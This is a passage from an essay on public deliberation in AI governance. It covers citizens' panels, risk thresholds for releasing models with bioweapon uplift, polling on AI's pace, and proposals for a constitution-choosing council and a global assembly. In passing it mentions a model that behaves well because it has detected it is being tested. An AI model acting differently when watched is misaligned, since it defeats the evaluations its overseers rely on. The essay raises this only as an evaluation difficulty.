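Some advocates don't accept that the slowness of deliberation is a problem. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation might slow things down just enough for decisions to gain legitimacy and take safety into account. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that panels chosen by lottery can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with the technology. That may be true of a panel whose members already know the subject, but recruiting and briefing a new one takes months, so a government that wanted quick answers would need a standing panel.

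Secrecy is harder to deal with because the information needed to diagnose a dangerous capability can itself be dangerous, as the forum essay acknowledges. A panel can decide what chance of an outbreak is acceptable without seeing the recipe for a pathogen, but it needs a reason to trust the estimated risk. An independent reviewer with access to the tests could report to the panel, or AI representatives could read the confidential material on members' behalf.

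A small panel also attracts people who want to influence it. Random selection gives some protection, because companies can't lobby members before knowing who they are. A standing panel loses that protection once its membership is public. Members may also ask a chatbot built by the company they are judging to explain the issue.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Himmelreich argues that wider participation would also be redundant, because existing institutions already govern AI. This argument depends on how well those institutions work. Frazier notes that by June 2026 the US Congress had passed no law in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. But a slow legislature may be a reason to fix the legislature rather than widen participation. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* makes a related criticism, accusing Landemore of removing the democracy from democracy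 by proposing to replace elected politicians with people chosen by lottery. The criticism has less force against a panel that a legislature sets up and can abolish, since voters still elect the legislature.

### How much risk is acceptable when releasing a model?

Many supporters of public participation would leave values to the public and facts to experts. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, wants the public to define values and priorities, and experts to handle the technical implementation. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, made a similar point in Stefanotti's podcast episode *#61 Deliberative Democracy and AI*.

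That is a sensible starting point, but facts and values are hard to separate in a real decision. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. A citizens' panel has decided that the chance of the release leading to an attack that kills a thousand people must be no higher than 1 in 500. It seems that specialists now only have to estimate the chance and compare it with that limit.

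But suppose one team of specialists estimates the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, so the developer can't release the model. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 1 in 1,000, so the developer can release it. Both calculations are valid, but the ordinary average gives much more weight to the team with the higher estimate, and how much weight that team should get depends partly on how cautious to be.

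Testing involves similar choices. A model that gives dangerous help in 3% of attempts has about a 5% chance of giving none in 100 attempts. If testers tried 1,000 times and got no dangerous help, they could rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the tests would take longer and cost more. Whether 100 attempts are enough depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or to delay a safe one. Evidence never settles a question completely, so somebody has to decide which mistake is worse, a problem philosophers call *inductive risk*.

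The panel's choice of limit depends on technical facts. A limit of 1 in 500 may sound strict for one model. But if the industry released 20 such models a year, each exactly at the limit and independent of the others, the chance of at least one attack would be about 4% in a year and 33% in a decade. Members who had accepted the limit might find that ten-year risk unacceptable.

Members would also need to know whether the developer could withdraw the model if something went wrong, which is impossible once people have downloaded its weights. If a rival's model already gave the same dangerous help, refusing to release this one would prevent less harm. If a filter removed nine-tenths of the risk but blocked 2% of doctors' legitimate questions, members would have to weigh the doctors' needs too.

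The panel and the specialists therefore need to take turns. The panel could propose a limit, and the specialists could show what it would mean over ten years and list every point where a more cautious analyst would have reached a different number. The panel could then set rules for those points, such as using the more worrying estimate whenever two teams disagree by more than a factor of ten. The specialists would still decide whether a test measured what they thought it measured, because a vote can't settle that.

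AI companies are some way from this. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading companies set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, but have no common benchmark. OpenAI's public survey was least likely to change the rules about catastrophes, where a choice of this kind would matter most.

### Can people learn enough, and from whom?

Panel members have to understand what an estimate means and what could make it wrong, though they don't have to become engineers. People in the Finnish and Dallas deliberations learned about familiar subjects such as immigration, where they could compare what they heard with their own experience. Hardly anyone could make that comparison when hearing about a model that behaves well because it has detected a test.

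Neither study varied the experts or the briefing materials, so neither can show how much the choice of witnesses matters. The jury theorem suggests it could matter a lot. One charming witness who persuades 21 members of a 101-person panel to adopt her opinion can reduce the panel's accuracy as much as the copied source in the table.

An organiser could test whether the choice of witnesses affects a panel's conclusions by running two panels on the same question with different witnesses. If the panels reached similar conclusions, the choice of witnesses would probably not explain the result. If they didn't, a government would know not to rely on either. The organiser could also give members some questions with known answers, including a plausible but false technical claim, and count how many still believed the claim after questioning the witnesses.

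Organisers could also let panel members choose some of the witnesses. In a dispute like the one between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, whoever picks the witnesses can decide which risks the panel hears about.

### Do experts and the public disagree about the danger?

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026.

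| Poll | What the figure measures | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | AI companies should stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News, January | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
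| CBS News/YouGov, September | AI companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |

Quinnipiac and CBS polled about a week apart, and both asked whether AI companies should stop or slow down, but their results differ by 22 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. A likely reason is the wording, since only Quinnipiac's options mentioned evaluating safety. In that poll 30% of respondents chose a complete stop, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. Many people may support a pause to evaluate safety but not slowing down for its own sake. A government that wanted to follow public opinion would need to know which of the two people supported, and respondents can't explain their answers in a poll.

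Some experts share the public's concern about the pace of AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years. But these examples don't show what most researchers think. To find that out and compare it with public opinion, a pollster would have to put the same questions to the public and to a random sample of researchers.

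The public and AI company employees may also want a slowdown for different reasons. Rose lists job losses, mental health, misinformation and environmental damage among the public's worries, while employees who want a slowdown often worry about losing control of AI. A pause until models pass safety tests might satisfy the employees but do nothing about jobs or electricity bills. An assembly asked only how fast AI should develop could agree with the employees and still be disappointed by the result.

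### Two proposals from 2026

Frazier wants a randomly selected council of citizens to choose the constitutions that guide AI models. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, instead want a global citizens' assembly, also randomly selected, to help slow the most advanced AI development.

| | Frazier | Landemore and Tang |
|---|---|---|
| What the public decides | Which constitutions qualify a model for federal contracts | How fast frontier AI should advance |
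| Who takes part | 100 Americans | People who reflect humanity's diversity |
| What experts do | Prepare the briefing, test the models, recommend changes | Check what the companies are doing |
| Why companies would comply | They want government contracts | They can trust that rivals are complying |

### A council that chooses constitutions

Members of Frazier's council would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on how AI works and how constitutions shape it. If the briefing were full-time, it would take about 500 hours, compared with about 40 for the whole Snohomish assembly. AI experts in government and industry would compile the materials, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would probably help vet them.

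The council would then select three constitutions written by others. AI companies, nonprofits and universities could submit candidates, and so could any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI would check the candidates for gaps and undue risks and study how models trained on each one behave. If models became so capable that a constitution was no longer adequate, CAISI could recall the council and suggest amendments.

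This division of labour is practical because comparing finished documents is easier than writing one, and members could look at how real models behaved before choosing. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 experiment couldn't look at model behaviour first. Companies could ignore the council by giving up federal contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

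Letting companies choose among three constitutions is a weakness, because a company could adopt whichever one restricted it least. The council could keep any of the three from being too lax by agreeing on minimum rules that all of them had to include.

During the briefing, industry experts have three months with the council members who will judge their companies' documents, and those companies would also supply some of the candidates. Members might come to see the available options as the only reasonable ones. Independent critics should have a guaranteed share of the briefing, and the council should be able to reject every candidate and ask for new ones.

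Frazier's proposal also does not cover some of the largest safety decisions. A constitution influences how a model behaves, but the council would have no say in whether a company trains a more dangerous model or uses it internally. The proposal also depends on models following their constitutions, which they do more reliably for some principles than for others.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

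Landemore and Tang begin by noting that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September 2026 that the industry should pace its development, and that Elon Musk agreed, yet none of them could simply slow down. American companies and officials argue that binding rules would let China win, so competition between countries keeps the competition between companies going.

Many people describe such races as a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think AI is more like a *stag hunt*, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone cooperates. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They would all prefer the stag, and give up on it only if they stop trusting each other.

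The difference is easy to see with some made-up payoffs.

| Your payoff | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

If you think your rival will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down gives you 4*q* on average, and racing gives you 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Slowing down is better when *q* is above two-thirds. Nobody has to force you to slow down, but you do need to be fairly confident that your rival will too. That is harder with more rivals. If you have four, each 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all of them do is about 66%, just short of the two-thirds you need.

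If the 3 becomes a 5, getting ahead of a rival is worth more than a shared slowdown. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does and trust no longer helps. Landemore and Tang's argument therefore depends on how much governments value being ahead. Their view is plausible if leaders believe an uncontrolled race could ruin the winner too. But Hendrix reports that when President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". A leader who means that literally values getting ahead more than a shared slowdown.

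If it is a stag hunt, Landemore and Tang think it requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which could provide the verification. But the companies themselves engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. An assembly independent of companies and national governments is meant to be more credible.

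Ordinary people can't inspect a data centre or read a model's internal workings, so the assembly would still depend on the evaluators. Its members could choose the evaluators, question them in public and decide what level of risk should trigger a pause. That would make the evaluators harder to capture, but wouldn't help if a country hid a project from them.

A global panel might also struggle to win the trust of both Washington and Beijing. A panel of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. American officials might not accept its judgement, and they might doubt that Chinese members could safely criticise their own government. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* cites ten European panels, with about 2,000 citizens in total, as evidence that people can deliberate across borders. Those panels had the support of EU institutions,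 whereas a global panel would need two rival powers to cooperate before it could recruit members.

A global assembly may also take too long. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes plans for a permanent one, but the assembly's initial focus was climate. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) proposes three stages for public input on what AI should be for. First, AI companies would consult hundreds of millions of their users through chatbots. This could produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. People would then deliberate online with AI facilitators. Finally, national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could approve, amend or replace the draft.

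Landemore admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the AI models summarising their answers aren't value-neutral. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any of those societies. She proposes letting people correct the draft in the slower stages. But early drafts tend to shape what comes later, and companies and governments may already have started using this one. An expiry date would help, because the draft would lapse unless a human assembly had approved it.
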